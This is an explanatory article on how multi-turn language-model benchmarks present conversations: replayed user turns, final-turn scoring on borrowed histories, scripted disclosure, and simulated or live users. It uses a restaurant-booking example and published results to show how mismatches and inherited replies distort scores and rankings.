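# Replaying fixed user turns versus live interaction in multi-turn evaluation

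## Ways to put a conversation to a model

A multi-turn evaluation tests a language model over a conversation instead of a single question. The tester can fix the user's turns in advance, from a recording or a script, or have a person or a second program answer the model's replies as they come. Fixed user turns require few resources and are the same for every model. But whoever wrote them had particular replies in mind, and a new model may reply differently.

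A *turn* is one message in a conversation, from either the user or the assistant (the model's role). The *history* is everything before the turn the model must write next.

### What the model receives

A chat model usually keeps nothing between replies. The program that runs the chat sends the whole history with each request and adds each reply to it. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, therefore calls the interface stateless by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to store the history on their own servers, so that the developer sends only the new message, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input.

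A model's own replies become part of its later input. If an assistant misreads a date in its first reply, the misreading is still in the history when it writes its third.

The history is a list of labelled messages, and anyone can write the assistant's part. Anthropic tells developers that the earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. *Create a conversation*, OpenAI's reference page for a similar interface, states a presumption that the model produced any message with the assistant label. A tester can therefore give a model a conversation that another model conducted and ask for the next reply. A history whose assistant replies did not come from the model under test is a *borrowed history*.

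### Static and interactive tests

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, divide tests by what happens after the model replies. They write qₜ for the input at turn t and rₜ for the reply, so that the history is hₜ = (q₁, r₁, …, qₜ). A static test is a fixed collection of pairs (hₜ, yₜ), where yₜ is the target, and the tester measures how well the model produces or ranks yₜ given hₜ. In an interactive test the next input depends on the reply:

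qₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | hₜ, rₜ)

A test is interactive if the model's reply affects what the model sees later. For example, a clarifying question may bring out a missing requirement, or a tutor's hint may change what the student says next. Interaction also changes what is graded. A question that solves nothing by itself can be the best reply, but only a test that continues the conversation can give credit for what the question brings out.

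The survey classifies MT-Bench, a well-known benchmark with pre-written user turns, as static. That label fits a little awkwardly because the tested model writes its own first reply, which is in the history when the second user turn arrives, so only the user's turns are fixed. A better, narrower criterion is whether the *user's next turn* depends on the model's last reply. *Live interaction* is any test where it does, whether a program or a person writes that turn. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction using the word "reactive", and classifies MT-Bench as non-reactive.

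### Five protocols

A *scenario* specifies, for one test conversation, the user's goal, the facts the user knows, and what counts as success. The *grader* is the program, model or person that scores the result.

**Final-turn scoring** gives the model a complete recorded history, including assistant replies it didn't write, and grades only the next reply. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test frontier models. It has 273 conversations of at most ten turns, each ending in a user turn that depends on something earlier. In one, the user asks for a restaurant, mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and at the end asks for dessert recipes. Other conversations test whether the model follows an instruction from the first turn, edits the right version of a document, or stands by what the assistant said before.

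To create these histories, one language model planned each conversation, another played the user, and one of six frontier models, picked at random, played the assistant. Human annotators then edited the conversations and kept only those on which at least three of the six models failed. This tilts the benchmark against those six, as its makers admit. Although the first drafts came from live exchanges, a new model taking the test receives a fixed history. For each conversation, an annotator also wrote a yes/no question, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts, which a judge model can answer from the final reply alone. The judge agreed with human raters about 94% of the time with these questions, but below 40% when it used the raw conversation.

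*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores a model's reply at every turn of a conversation, not only the last. GPT-4 generated its 1,388 dialogues, and human annotators screened them. At each turn, the tested model receives the curated dialogue up to that point instead of its own earlier replies. GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest score becomes the dialogue's score, on the reasoning that one bad reply can spoil a closely connected exchange.

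A variant called *resampling* uses conversations recorded from real traffic. The tester cuts a conversation off after a user turn, keeps the opening part, called the *prefix*, and has a new model write the next reply in place of the original.

**Replay** sends the fixed user turns in order while the tested model writes every assistant reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the early example, MT-Bench, which has 80 questions of two user turns each. The benchmark's designers wrote the user turns rather than taking them from recorded conversations, but the procedure is the same. The model answers the first turn and then receives the second, whatever its answer was. Many of the second turns suit almost any answer, such as "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." A judge model grades both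 replies to each question, and the score is the average over all 160 replies. When Zheng and colleagues split the two turns into separate prompts, the judge had trouble locating the assistant's earlier response, so they showed it the full conversation. Frontier models were already close to a perfect score on MT-Bench when MultiChallenge appeared, and the benchmark now matters mainly as a design that others copied.

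In **scripted disclosure by template**, a program holds the facts of the scenario and releases them in a set order through fixed sentence patterns, instead of replaying a recording. Chen and colleagues use this as a comparison condition called Fixed Disclosure. As in replay, the tested model writes all its own replies, but the user turns contain nothing left over from a conversation with another assistant.

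**A simulated user** is a program, usually a language model with instructions, that reads each reply and writes the next user turn. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used one to test customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A task counts as a success only if the shop's or airline's database ends in the one correct state and the agent gave the user the required information, regardless of the route the conversation took. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same simulator model, prompts and settings for every model it tests, but the simulated user's messages adapt to each reply.

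**A live person** can play the user with or without a scenario. On Chatbot Arena, the companion to MT-Bench, visitors bring their own questions, talk to two anonymous models at once and vote for the better one. The τ-USI study instead gave people set tasks. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes it as covering 165 tasks from τ²-Bench, a successor of τ-bench, with three human users for each task.

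| Protocol | Who writes the earlier assistant replies | Who writes the user turns | What the grader scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-turn scoring | Another model or a person | Fixed, from a recording or an edited draft | The next reply only | MultiChallenge: one reply, yes/no question. MT-Bench-101: repeated at each turn, lowest score counts |
| Replay | The tested model | Fixed, from a recording or an author | Each reply, or the last one | MT-Bench (2023): two turns, both graded |
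| Scripted disclosure by template | The tested model | A program with fixed sentence patterns | Usually the last reply, against the scenario | Fixed Disclosure in TurnFlow |
| Simulated user | The tested model | A language model that reads each reply | The outcome, or the whole conversation | τ-bench: final database and required information |
| Live person | The tested model | A person who reads each reply | The outcome, or the person's own verdict | Chatbot Arena: votes. τ-USI: set tasks |

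### One booking, five set-ups

For example, a recorded conversation might show a user booking a restaurant in four turns. The user first asks for a table on Friday evening, and the assistant replies, "For how many?" The user says six. The assistant asks where, and the user wants something Italian in Leeds. The assistant then offers a restaurant with tables at 7:00 and 8:30, and the user replies, "The later one, please." A tester now wants to try a new model, which would answer the opening request with an equally sensible question, "Which city?"

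In final-turn scoring, the new model receives all four user turns and the three recorded assistant replies, including the question "For how many?", and writes only the closing message. The grader checks that this message confirms a table for six at 8:30.

Under replay, the program sends the opening request, the new model asks "Which city?", and the program sends the next recorded turn, which says six. This is a *mismatch*, a fixed user turn that does not fit the reply it now follows. The program then sends the two remaining turns the same way.

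For scripted disclosure, the tester first reduces the recording to a scenario: Friday evening, six guests, Leeds, Italian food, and the later table if there is a choice. The program then states these facts in a set order, regardless of what the model has just asked. Its second turn might be "The number of guests is six."

A simulated user gets the same facts in the form of private instructions. When the model asks "Which city?", the simulated user answers that it is Leeds. The conversation may take three user turns or six, and its wording will differ between runs. A live person can work from the same facts on a card. In both cases the grader can check only the booking, regardless of how the conversation led to it.

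### The word "static"

Papers use "static" for several of these set-ups. Li and colleagues apply it to MT-Bench, which uses replay. *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses it only for final-turn scoring, in older tests that gave a model a human-written history and scored single responses. It describes MT-Bench separately, as relying on pre-written user messages. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of systems that answer questions about tables, applies "static" to any protocol that fixes all inputs upfront, including a single standalone question.

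In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2026) use "static" in a further sense. They describe logs as static when the model only answers a final query, but they also call benchmarks static because the test items never change and models soon master them. This second criticism is about benchmarks becoming outdated, regardless of who writes the user turns.

The confusion matters because a low score means something different in each case. A model that fails a MultiChallenge item has failed to continue a conversation whose earlier replies it didn't write. In MT-Bench, a failure at the second turn may instead result from the model's own first reply.

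### Three standards of comparison

*Reproducibility* means that a second run, or a second laboratory, would get the same score, and that different models face the same test. Final-turn scoring has the strongest claim to it. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, uses final-turn scoring so that every model receives the same context. It rejects replay because even a slightly different first reply can invalidate the recorded turns that follow. Replay keeps only the user's turns constant, and with a simulated user both sides of the conversation can vary. Even identical input does not guarantee identical output, since models normally sample their replies at random.

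*Validity* is whether the score reflects behaviour in real use. *PersonaForge* (2026) finds that users respond to files, command outputs and the assistant's earlier decisions, and reports explicit signals of an error, identified by a list of correction phrases, in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. These were long sessions with tool-using agents, averaging nearly a hundred tool calls, so the figure may not carry over to ordinary chat. Still, a replayed complaint can only concern the recorded assistant's mistake. Live interaction avoids this problem, but a simulated user may not behave as real people do.

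*Cost* includes building the test as well as running it. Trained annotators needed 73.6 minutes to finish one MultiChallenge conversation from a machine-made draft, and 154.4 minutes from scratch. At the faster rate, 273 conversations take about 335 hours. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) notes that each new kind of task needs fresh conversations and labels. Running the booking example takes one reply from the tested model under final-turn scoring and four under replay. A simulated user adds its own model calls, and with a live person, evaluators have to find, pay and wait for someone every time a new model comes out.

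## Where a recorded user turn stops fitting

When a recorded user turn is replayed after a new model's reply, it may still make sense, sometimes only by luck, or it may leave the conversation with no way to continue. All of this can happen within the four turns of the booking example.

### The booking, turn by turn

In a restaurant booking, the new model has asked "Which city?", but the second recorded user turn is "six". The model could reasonably read this as six people or six o'clock. Suppose it guesses six people and asks for the city again.

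The third recorded turn asks for something Italian in Leeds, which fits the conversation again, but only by luck, because the recorded assistant happened to ask for the location at this point. So far the replay has wasted one exchange.

The model now finds three Italian restaurants with room for six, lists them, and asks which one the user would like. The recorded assistant had picked a single restaurant and offered two times. The last recorded user turn, "The later one, please", chooses between those times, so it doesn't answer the model's question. If the model asks what the user means, it gets no reply because the recording has no more user turns. If it picks a restaurant and a time itself, it may pick the wrong ones. The grader checks for a table for six at 8:30 and will probably record a failure, even though every reply from the model was sensible.

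### Five kinds of mismatch

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, call the cause of such breaks a "policy mismatch". A policy here is a system's way of choosing what to say next, and two good assistants can have different ones. The resulting mismatches fall into five kinds.

| Mismatch | What the tested model writes | The next fixed user turn |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered question | "Which city?" | "Six." |
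| Early answer | "I've booked you a table for two at 7:00." | "There will be six of us." |
| Missing referent | "I found one restaurant, with a table at 8:30." | "The second option, please." |
| Refusal or early finish | "I'm not able to make bookings." | "Great. Does it have parking?" |
| Changed state | "I've cancelled Friday and will look at Saturday." | "Keep Friday, but make it six people." |

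Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with recorded user turns that don't answer the tested system's question. In one example, a user wants Indian food, and the recorded system asks about price. The tested system instead asks which part of town the user prefers, but the next user turn is still "Expensive would be great." In another, the user needs a taxi and the tested system asks where the journey starts, but the recorded user replies with an arrival time.

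**Early answers** come from models that guess instead of asking. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) sorts assistant replies into types, including a complete answer attempt, a single clarifying question, a list of questions, a general discussion and a refusal. If the recorded assistant asked a clarifying question and the new model attempts an answer, the next fixed turn will often supply a fact that the model has already assumed. The result can look almost natural, since real users do correct assistants. But a real user who had just heard about a table for two would probably object to it, while the recorded turn can't mention it because it was written before the new model answered.

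**Missing referents** arise because users often refer to what the assistant has just said instead of repeating it. *Lost with a Map* (2026) gives an idea of how often, using MultiWOZ, a large collection of human-written conversations about hotels, restaurants and similar services. A program that searched only the user's turns for place names missed 1,576 of them. Of these, 1,014 appeared only in the system's turns, as when a user accepts a recommendation with "book it". If the tested model has recommended a different place, "book it" refers to the wrong one. This is harder to notice than a mismatched "The later one, please", because the conversation still reads well.

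If the model refuses a request, any later user turn that depends on its help no longer fits. A capable model may also do in one reply what took the recorded assistant three, and the next user turns are then requests for work it has already done.

**Changed state** matters when the model can use tools, such as a booking system or a file store. The next user turn may fit the conversation but no longer match the state of the system after the model's actions. Recorded tool results can also fail to match. If the script includes the output of a search for Leeds, that output is wrong for a model that searched for York.

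### Scores that are too low and too high

A mismatch can lower a score in several ways. The model may use one of the script's limited turns to repeat its question. It may act on a misreading, such as taking "six" for a time. A judge model that reads the whole transcript may also mark the assistant down because the conversation is incoherent, without working out which side caused the problem. These penalties affect models that ask different questions from the recorded assistant, or the same questions in a different order, however good the questions are.

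Replay can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a careless model answers the opening request with "Sure, I'll find you something nice!" and asks nothing. The script still gives it the number of guests, followed by the city and the cuisine, so it has every fact it needs by the third turn. In real use, the same model might have booked a table for two in the wrong city. A recorded correction helps even more, because a line such as "No, Leeds in Yorkshire, not the one in Kent" can prevent a mistake the model was about to make.

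These errors favour models that resemble the recorded assistant and models that ask few questions, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Replay can therefore change model rankings as well as scores.

### Scripted turns on a function-calling leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a current example. The leaderboard tests function calling, in which a model requests an action from software, such as placing an order or moving a file. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines how the multi-turn part of the leaderboard's fourth version treats a model that asks for clarification.

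That part has 800 items, each with a scripted user and a reference list of the calls the item's author expects at each turn. If the reference has a call at some turn and the model makes none, the item fails. Otherwise the scorer compares the simulated environment's state with the state the reference calls produce, and checks that the model has obtained the information those calls return. An item passes only if every turn passes.

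In two of the four categories, one turn lacks something the model needs. Either the user leaves out a value or the tester removes a function from the model's tool list. Under the official instructions, the model should then ask for what is missing instead of calling a tool, so the reference list for that turn is empty and the scorer skips the turn. The next scripted turn supplies the missing item whether or not the model asked.

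Liu and Han describe an item in which the user wants to buy shares but doesn't say which. A cautious model asks, while a reckless one guesses a company and places the order. The scorer doesn't check either reply at that turn, but the guessed order goes through and may cause a failure later by leaving the environment in the wrong state. The scripted user then names the company. If the cautious model asks the user to confirm before it spends the money, it gets no answer, the turn contains no call, and the item fails. A model can also fail an item by finishing the work a turn earlier than scripted. The leaderboard once checked the turn with the missing information, but its maintainers removed the check eight days later.

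To measure what the official score leaves out, Liu and Han used the fact that each incomplete item has a complete twin. The two conversations are the same except that one piece of information is missing from one turn. At that turn they recorded only whether the model attempted a call that changes something, such as an order or a file write, and not a mere lookup. Their measure is

decision accuracy = ½ × [P(attempt | information present) + P(no attempt | information missing)]

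A model that always acts or never acts gets 50% decision accuracy. On 223 pairs, gpt-5.4 had the highest decision accuracy of seven models, at 80.7%, but it ranked sixth on the official score for the same incomplete items, at 32.7%. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, had 77.4% decision accuracy and an official score of 52.5%. The top six models are close on decision accuracy and their error ranges overlap, so gpt-5.4's first place is not secure. Even so, worse judgement about when to act doesn't explain why its official score is almost 20 points lower than Qwen3.5-9B's.

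When Liu and Han added a line telling gpt-5.4 not to ask questions, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. In the category with missing values, the share of turns where it attempted a consequential call without the information doubled from 11.4% to 22.8%. Its decision accuracy barely changed, rising 1.1 points (95% interval −2.5 to +4.8). The opposite instruction, given to gemma-4-31B-it, improved its decisions by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories. A developer tuning a model to this leaderboard would therefore have a reason to train it not to ask questions.

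### How fast a script breaks down

Even rare mismatches add up over a long script. Suppose each reply leaves the next scripted turn usable with probability p. The first user turn always fits, so a script of n user turns has n − 1 places where it can break, and

P(no mismatch anywhere) = pⁿ⁻¹

The probability that a ten-turn script has no mismatches is p⁹, which is 0.63 at p = 0.95 and 0.39 at p = 0.90. For a four-turn script like the restaurant booking, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.73. For 90% of ten-turn scripts to have no mismatches, p would have to be almost 0.99.

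The calculation makes two assumptions that are not quite true: that p is the same at every turn and in every conversation, and that the turns are independent. Some scripts are much more robust than others. If half of them never break and the other half have p = 0.90, the average p is 0.95, but 69% of the ten-turn scripts survive instead of 63%. But a conversation that has already moved away from the recording is more likely to produce another mismatch, so p probably falls as the script goes on. The formula also counts harmless mismatches as fatal, although the conversation in the booking example recovered from its first mismatch.

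No general estimate of p exists, but Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) report in *Tokengeist* how much help two small models needed to stay close to a recording. They study how to trace a claim in a model's answer back to its sources earlier in the conversation. One experiment required conversations in which the model being studied had written the assistant's side, so they replayed 109 conversations from ConFETTI, a function-calling benchmark, and 129 airline conversations from τ-bench, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant.

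The program also copied the tool results from the record and kept each recorded tool call as a tool call and each message to the user as a message. The model generated only the function and arguments for each call and the wording of each message.

- At a tool call, the model got up to eight attempts, and the program kept the first that matched the recorded call apart from small differences in form.
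- At a message to the user, it got four attempts, and the program kept the one closest in meaning to the recorded message. In the τ-bench conversations, if even the closest was too far off, the program put the recorded message back, which happened for 1.5–1.7% of replies.
- If every attempt was of the wrong type, the program added a one-line instruction that fixed the type for that turn. Typically the model had called a tool where the recorded assistant asked the user for a missing detail.

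The program had to force the type in this way on 16.4–20.2% of assistant turns. That suggests a p of roughly 0.8 for these models without the help, which would leave about 13% of ten-turn scripts intact. This is a loose guess, because the next user turn may still fit after a reply of the wrong type or fail to fit after one of the right type. Today's frontier models might also follow the recorded course more closely than models with seven or eight billion parameters, or depart from it more often because they can do more in one step.

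Tool calls were harder to reproduce. Even with eight attempts, the models matched only 44.1–50.8% of the recorded calls. In the τ-bench conversations, the most common failure was making a different number of calls than the recording had, because the original agent, gpt-4.1, often made several at once.

Tang and colleagues then analysed only claims for which the model had itself written every assistant turn on the path back to the source. This rule suited their purpose but favoured short paths. In the τ-bench conversations, the surviving claims had an average path length of 3.4 steps for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen, compared with 4.8 and 5.0 for all claims. Anyone who discards broken replays can expect the same bias, because conversations with the longest chains of dependence are the most likely to break. A tester who wants to know what a model would do by itself can't use the forcing, because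 choosing between a question and an action is part of what the test should measure.

### MultiWOZ with fixed and live users

Cheng and colleagues measured how scores change when a live simulated user replaces the fixed turns. They first tested three dialogue systems from 2021 on MultiWOZ by replay, the usual method for this dataset. They then trained a simulated user on the same dataset. It received the goal behind each conversation and tracked which parts of the goal had not yet been met.

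The table gives two standard rates for this dataset. "Inform" is the share of conversations in which the system offers a suitable place or service, and "success" is the share in which it also supplies the details the user asked for. Coherence is the average score from a classifier that the researchers trained to tell real pairs of neighbouring turns from random pairs.

| System | Inform, fixed → live | Success, fixed → live | Coherence, fixed → live |
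|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 91.9 → 95.1 | 82.8 → 92.0 | 82.7 → 97.0 |
| PPTOD | 92.0 → 91.5 | 79.9 → 86.2 | 82.8 → 95.9 |
| MTTOD | 94.3 → 94.0 | 85.4 → 91.0 | 83.7 → 97.1 |

Success rose by 5.6 to 9.2 points with the simulated user, and UBAR moved one point ahead of MTTOD, which had led with fixed turns. The inform rate hardly changed for two of the systems, so the fixed turns did most of their harm after the system had found a suitable place. This fits the missing referents described above, though the study didn't test that explanation.

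The coherence scores are the more direct evidence of mismatches. They average two kinds of pair, a user turn with the reply to it and a reply with the next user turn. The first kind is usually coherent even under replay, because the system has read the user's message. The drop to about 83 therefore probably comes mostly from the second kind and understates how badly the fixed user turns fit. The taxi exchange scored 57.2. The original human conversations averaged 93.1, a little below the conversations with the simulated user, so the classifier seems to score predictable text somewhat higher.

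Cheng and colleagues conclude that the mismatch had held scores down more than any weakness of the systems. That goes somewhat further than the experiment supports, because replacing the recorded users changed two things. The new user turns fitted the replies, but they also came from a program that had learned from the same data as the systems, so its requests may have been easier to understand. When the researchers trained MTTOD and the simulated user together to maximise success, the success rate reached 97.1%, but some replies became as terse as "Cote is cb21uf", a restaurant's name followed by its postcode. High success with a simulated user can also mean that the two programs have adapted to each other.

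### Emotional support and film recommendations

The problem extends beyond bookings, where facts have to arrive in some order. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed 30 conversations from ESConv, a collection in which one person seeks emotional support from another. Five models each played the supporter, and a judge model scored the result out of ten.

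Three of the models also had scores from invented scenarios with a simulated user, and all three did worse in the replay:

| Model | Simulated user | ESConv replay |
|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-4-7 | 9.06 | 8.29 |
| gpt-5.4-pro | 8.82 | 7.29 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 8.34 | 7.83 |

The average drop was 0.94 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that real people's messages are harder to respond to well. But they also warn that the seekers were answering a human supporter, so the replay creates a conversation that never took place. This mismatch could also explain the drop. If a model asks what happened at work and the seeker's next message is about something else, the model will look inattentive if it follows the seeker and pushy if it returns to its question. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it changed both who wrote the user turns and whether the user could respond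 to the model. The two lower-scoring models also switched order, but three models are too few to say much about rankings.

Offline tests of conversational recommenders, systems that suggest films or products during a chat, avoid mismatches by scoring the final turn. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) describes the usual procedure as comparing the system's recommendation with the one in the recording. The score therefore still depends on a single recorded conversation, which supplies the correct answer. In ReDial, a common dataset of film conversations, more than 80% of cases have just one correct film, and any other suggestion counts as wrong even if the user would have liked it. Scores can also be too high, because the correct film is sometimes one that the conversation has already mentioned.

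Bernard and Balog compared offline scores with the satisfaction of real users in 467 live conversations with nine systems, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.07 for Recall@1, which checks whether the system's top suggestion is the recorded one, and 0.67 for the share of live conversations in which the user accepted a recommendation. The comparison slightly favors the acceptance figures, because they came from the same conversations that the users rated, while the Recall@1 values came from an earlier paper. Still, a τ of 0.07 gives little reason to choose a recommender by its offline score.

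### Turns that survive

Some user turns work after almost any reply. A tester can find them by covering the assistant's last message and checking whether the next user turn still makes sense.

*Contentless pushback* such as "Are you sure?" raises a doubt without saying what is wrong, so it fits any reply that makes a claim, but not one that asks a question, such as "Which city?" After a correct answer, it tests whether the model gives in under pressure, and after a wrong one, whether the model finds its mistake. The grader therefore has to take the model's first answer into account. Pushback with content fits fewer replies. For example, "But the capital is Canberra" only works if the model has named another city.

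*Self-contained requests* include all the facts they depend on, as in "Find an Italian restaurant in Leeds with a table for six at 8:30 on Friday." The first turn of almost any conversation is self-contained, and later turns can be too. MT-Bench's request to rewrite the previous response isn't quite self-contained, but it only requires that a previous response exists. MT-Bench also has only two turns per question, so only the second can fail to fit the conversation.

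*Changes of topic* fit because they don't depend on the model's last reply. "Leave the restaurant for now. How do I get red wine out of a shirt?" works whether the model has just booked a table, asked a question or refused. The user can also refer back to their own earlier turns, for example by returning to the restaurant later and asking how many guests they mentioned, because those turns are the same in every run.

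Fixed turns of these kinds can test whether a model remembers what the user said, keeps following an instruction from the first turn, or holds its position when challenged. They are much less useful for testing whether it asks for the right information, because the next turn will be the same whatever it asks. Keeping only the conversations that still make sense when replayed also produces an unrepresentative sample. It excludes conversations in which users compare options, answer questions or correct misunderstandings, because those turns depend most on what the assistant has just said.

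## When the earlier replies belong to another model

Final-turn scoring avoids the mismatches that spoil a replay, because every user turn still follows the reply it answered. The conversation is coherent, but another model wrote the earlier replies.

### What the score measures

Suppose the new model in the restaurant booking confirms a table for six at 8:30 and gets full marks. It knew the number of guests because the recorded assistant had asked, and it knew about the later table because the recorded assistant had offered it. As under replay, a model that never asks anything could do just as well. The recorded replies can also put a model at a disadvantage. If the recorded assistant had searched in the wrong Leeds, the new model would start with that error and have to notice it.

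Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, write the result of such a test as Q(c | H), the quality of a candidate model c given the history H. In real use, the model's own replies help determine which histories it has to deal with. If P_c is the distribution of histories that arise when users talk to model c, and P_r the distribution when they talk to the recorded assistant r, the average quality of the next reply is

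in use: E[Q(c | H)] with H ~ P_c

in final-turn scoring: E[Q(c | H)] with H ~ P_r

The two averages are equal if both assistants lead users into the same situations or if the history doesn't affect the quality of the reply, but neither is likely in a long conversation.

Giving every model the same history removes one source of noise from the comparison, but the choice of histories can still favour some models over others. For example, six models were used to help draft MultiChallenge. When one of them is tested, some of the histories began as its own output, whereas a newer model always continues histories that began elsewhere. This may partly offset the benchmark's bias against those six.

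Sometimes a tester wants to know Q(c | H) itself. A user may switch models mid-conversation, or a company may replace the model behind its assistant while conversations are still open. The new model then continues a conversation containing replies it didn't write. Resampling relies on the same quantity, with histories that at least come from real use.

### Better and worse histories for the same user turns

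Zhu and colleagues measured how much H matters in role-play, where the model plays a character in a story and the user takes part. They chose five real conversations of more than 20 rounds and used a language model to rewrite the character's side of each twice. One version was specific, natural and responsive to what the user did, while the other was more generic and repetitive. Both kept the user's turns, the plot events and any earlier promises, and the rewriting instructions ruled out contradictions and refusals, so the two histories told the same story with different writing quality.

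Four models then continued each version at 20 points per conversation. At each point the model received the rewritten history and the next real user message, and a judge model scored its reply from 1 to 5. The reply did not become part of the history for the next point. Each average in the table covers 100 replies.

| Model | After improved history | After degraded history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
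| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |

The average difference is 0.33 points, which Zhu and colleagues split into a gain of about 0.21 from improved histories and a loss of about 0.13 from degraded ones, both relative to the original conversations. These two figures are less reliable because the four models never continued the original histories. All four are compared with the same baseline of 4.43, which comes from a single set of 100 reference replies. By this measure, GPT-5.1 gains 0.26 points from a degraded history, probably only because it writes better replies than those in the reference set.

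The order of the four models hardly changes. Sonnet 4.6 is 0.07 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro after improved histories and 0.01 behind it after degraded ones, but with five conversations that change is too small to call a reversal. The gaps between models change much more. GPT-5.1 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.37 points after improved histories and by 0.84 after degraded ones, so a benchmark with histories from a weak assistant would more than double the apparent gap.

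The judge also reads the history, so its scores might reflect the quality of the history regardless of what the tested model wrote. To check this, Zhu and colleagues kept the tested model's replies the same and swapped the histories that the judge saw.

| Replies | Judge sees improved history | Judge sees degraded history |
|---|---|---|
| Written after improved history | 4.64 | 4.50 |
| Written after degraded history | 3.85 | 4.30 |

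Showing the judge the improved history lowered the score by 0.16 points on average. Most of that drop comes from the weaker replies, which look worse next to good writing. The replies the models wrote after improved histories scored 0.49 points higher than the others, averaged over both columns. The history therefore changed what the models wrote, and the judge's reaction to it hid part of the effect.

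Role-play may be an extreme case. A model playing a character is supposed to keep up the style of the earlier turns, so dull turns are likely to produce more dull turns. The style of earlier turns has less room to affect a database query. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model should help create the conversation on which it is judged. In PALATE, their benchmark, simulated users trained on real people's chats talk to each model from the character's opening line.

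### Conversations with the model's replies removed

Earlier replies also matter in tasks that have right answers. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 627 tasks from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which cover function calls, code, database queries, mathematics, descriptions of tables and summaries. In one condition, the model got the full instructions in a single message. In the other, a simulated user revealed them over several turns. All five models scored lower over several turns, by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1.

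To test whether the models' own replies contributed to this, the researchers replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged" in the finished conversations. They then resent the recorded user messages, and the same model wrote a new final reply. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041).

That small average combines large effects in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores on function calls by 0.223 but lowered them on code by 0.133, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 across the tasks, while the other four models' scores rose. In tasks graded pass or fail, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures.

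The filler also made the histories much shorter, which could have helped by itself. On a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues therefore repeated the filler until it had as many words as the reply it replaced. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version. Word counts only roughly match token counts, but length doesn't seem to explain the result.

They then replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", sent the remaining recorded user messages, and had the model write all its later replies again. This experiment used 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instructions. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one edit raised the final score. But in an average conversation, 57.6% of the edits changed nothing, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt.

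The 63.7% figure is less impressive than it sounds because each conversation had about six replies to edit, which gave the model about six new attempts at a task that had gone badly once. Some of those attempts would have gone better without any edit. Li and colleagues tested for this with an unedited replay, which kept the original reply and had the model regenerate everything after it, as in the edited version. They ran this control on 40 conversations with one open model, Qwen3-14B. Of 219 edits, 57 scored better than the unedited replay, 35 scored worse and 127 scored the same.

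Editing beat regeneration alone by an average of 0.085 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). Without the control, the average gain across all 237 conversations and all five models was 0.148. The two groups of conversations differ, so the gap between these averages may not be due to luck alone, but it suggests that luck played a considerable part. The researchers also repeated 60 of the largest effects twice more, with the models set to give their most likely output each time. Only 43 came out the same way (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs.

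An edited reply had almost the same effect however far it was from the final request. A tester therefore can't make a history borrowed from another model safe by letting the new model rewrite only the last reply or two.

These results capture a reply's effect on the text the model reads later, but not its effect on what the user says next, because the recorded user messages stay the same when the replies change. A user who asked for a program and got "Acknowledged" would complain, ask again or leave, and one who got a faulty draft might point out the fault. Li and colleagues state this limit. In a live conversation, a bad reply could do more damage than they measured if it misleads the user, or less if the user corrects it.

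A filler word is also an unusual substitute for a model's own earlier replies. Final-turn benchmarks instead give the model another assistant's real replies, which is closer to how Chen and colleagues transferred histories between models in TurnFlow.

### Correct histories and accumulating errors

Some benchmarks include only good replies in the conversation history. In MT-Bench-101, if a model makes a mistake at turn three, a curated reply replaces the model's own in the history for turn four, whereas in real use the mistake would remain.

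Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how large the difference can be for programs that learn by imitating an expert, such as a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Such a program may do well in the situations in the recordings, then drift slightly off course into a situation the human never encountered. Their argument also applies to conversations.

Let T be the number of turns, and let ε_t be the probability of a mistake at turn t when all the earlier replies are correct. A test with correct histories measures the average of these probabilities, ε. If mistakes had no effect on later turns, the expected number of mistakes in a conversation would be εT.

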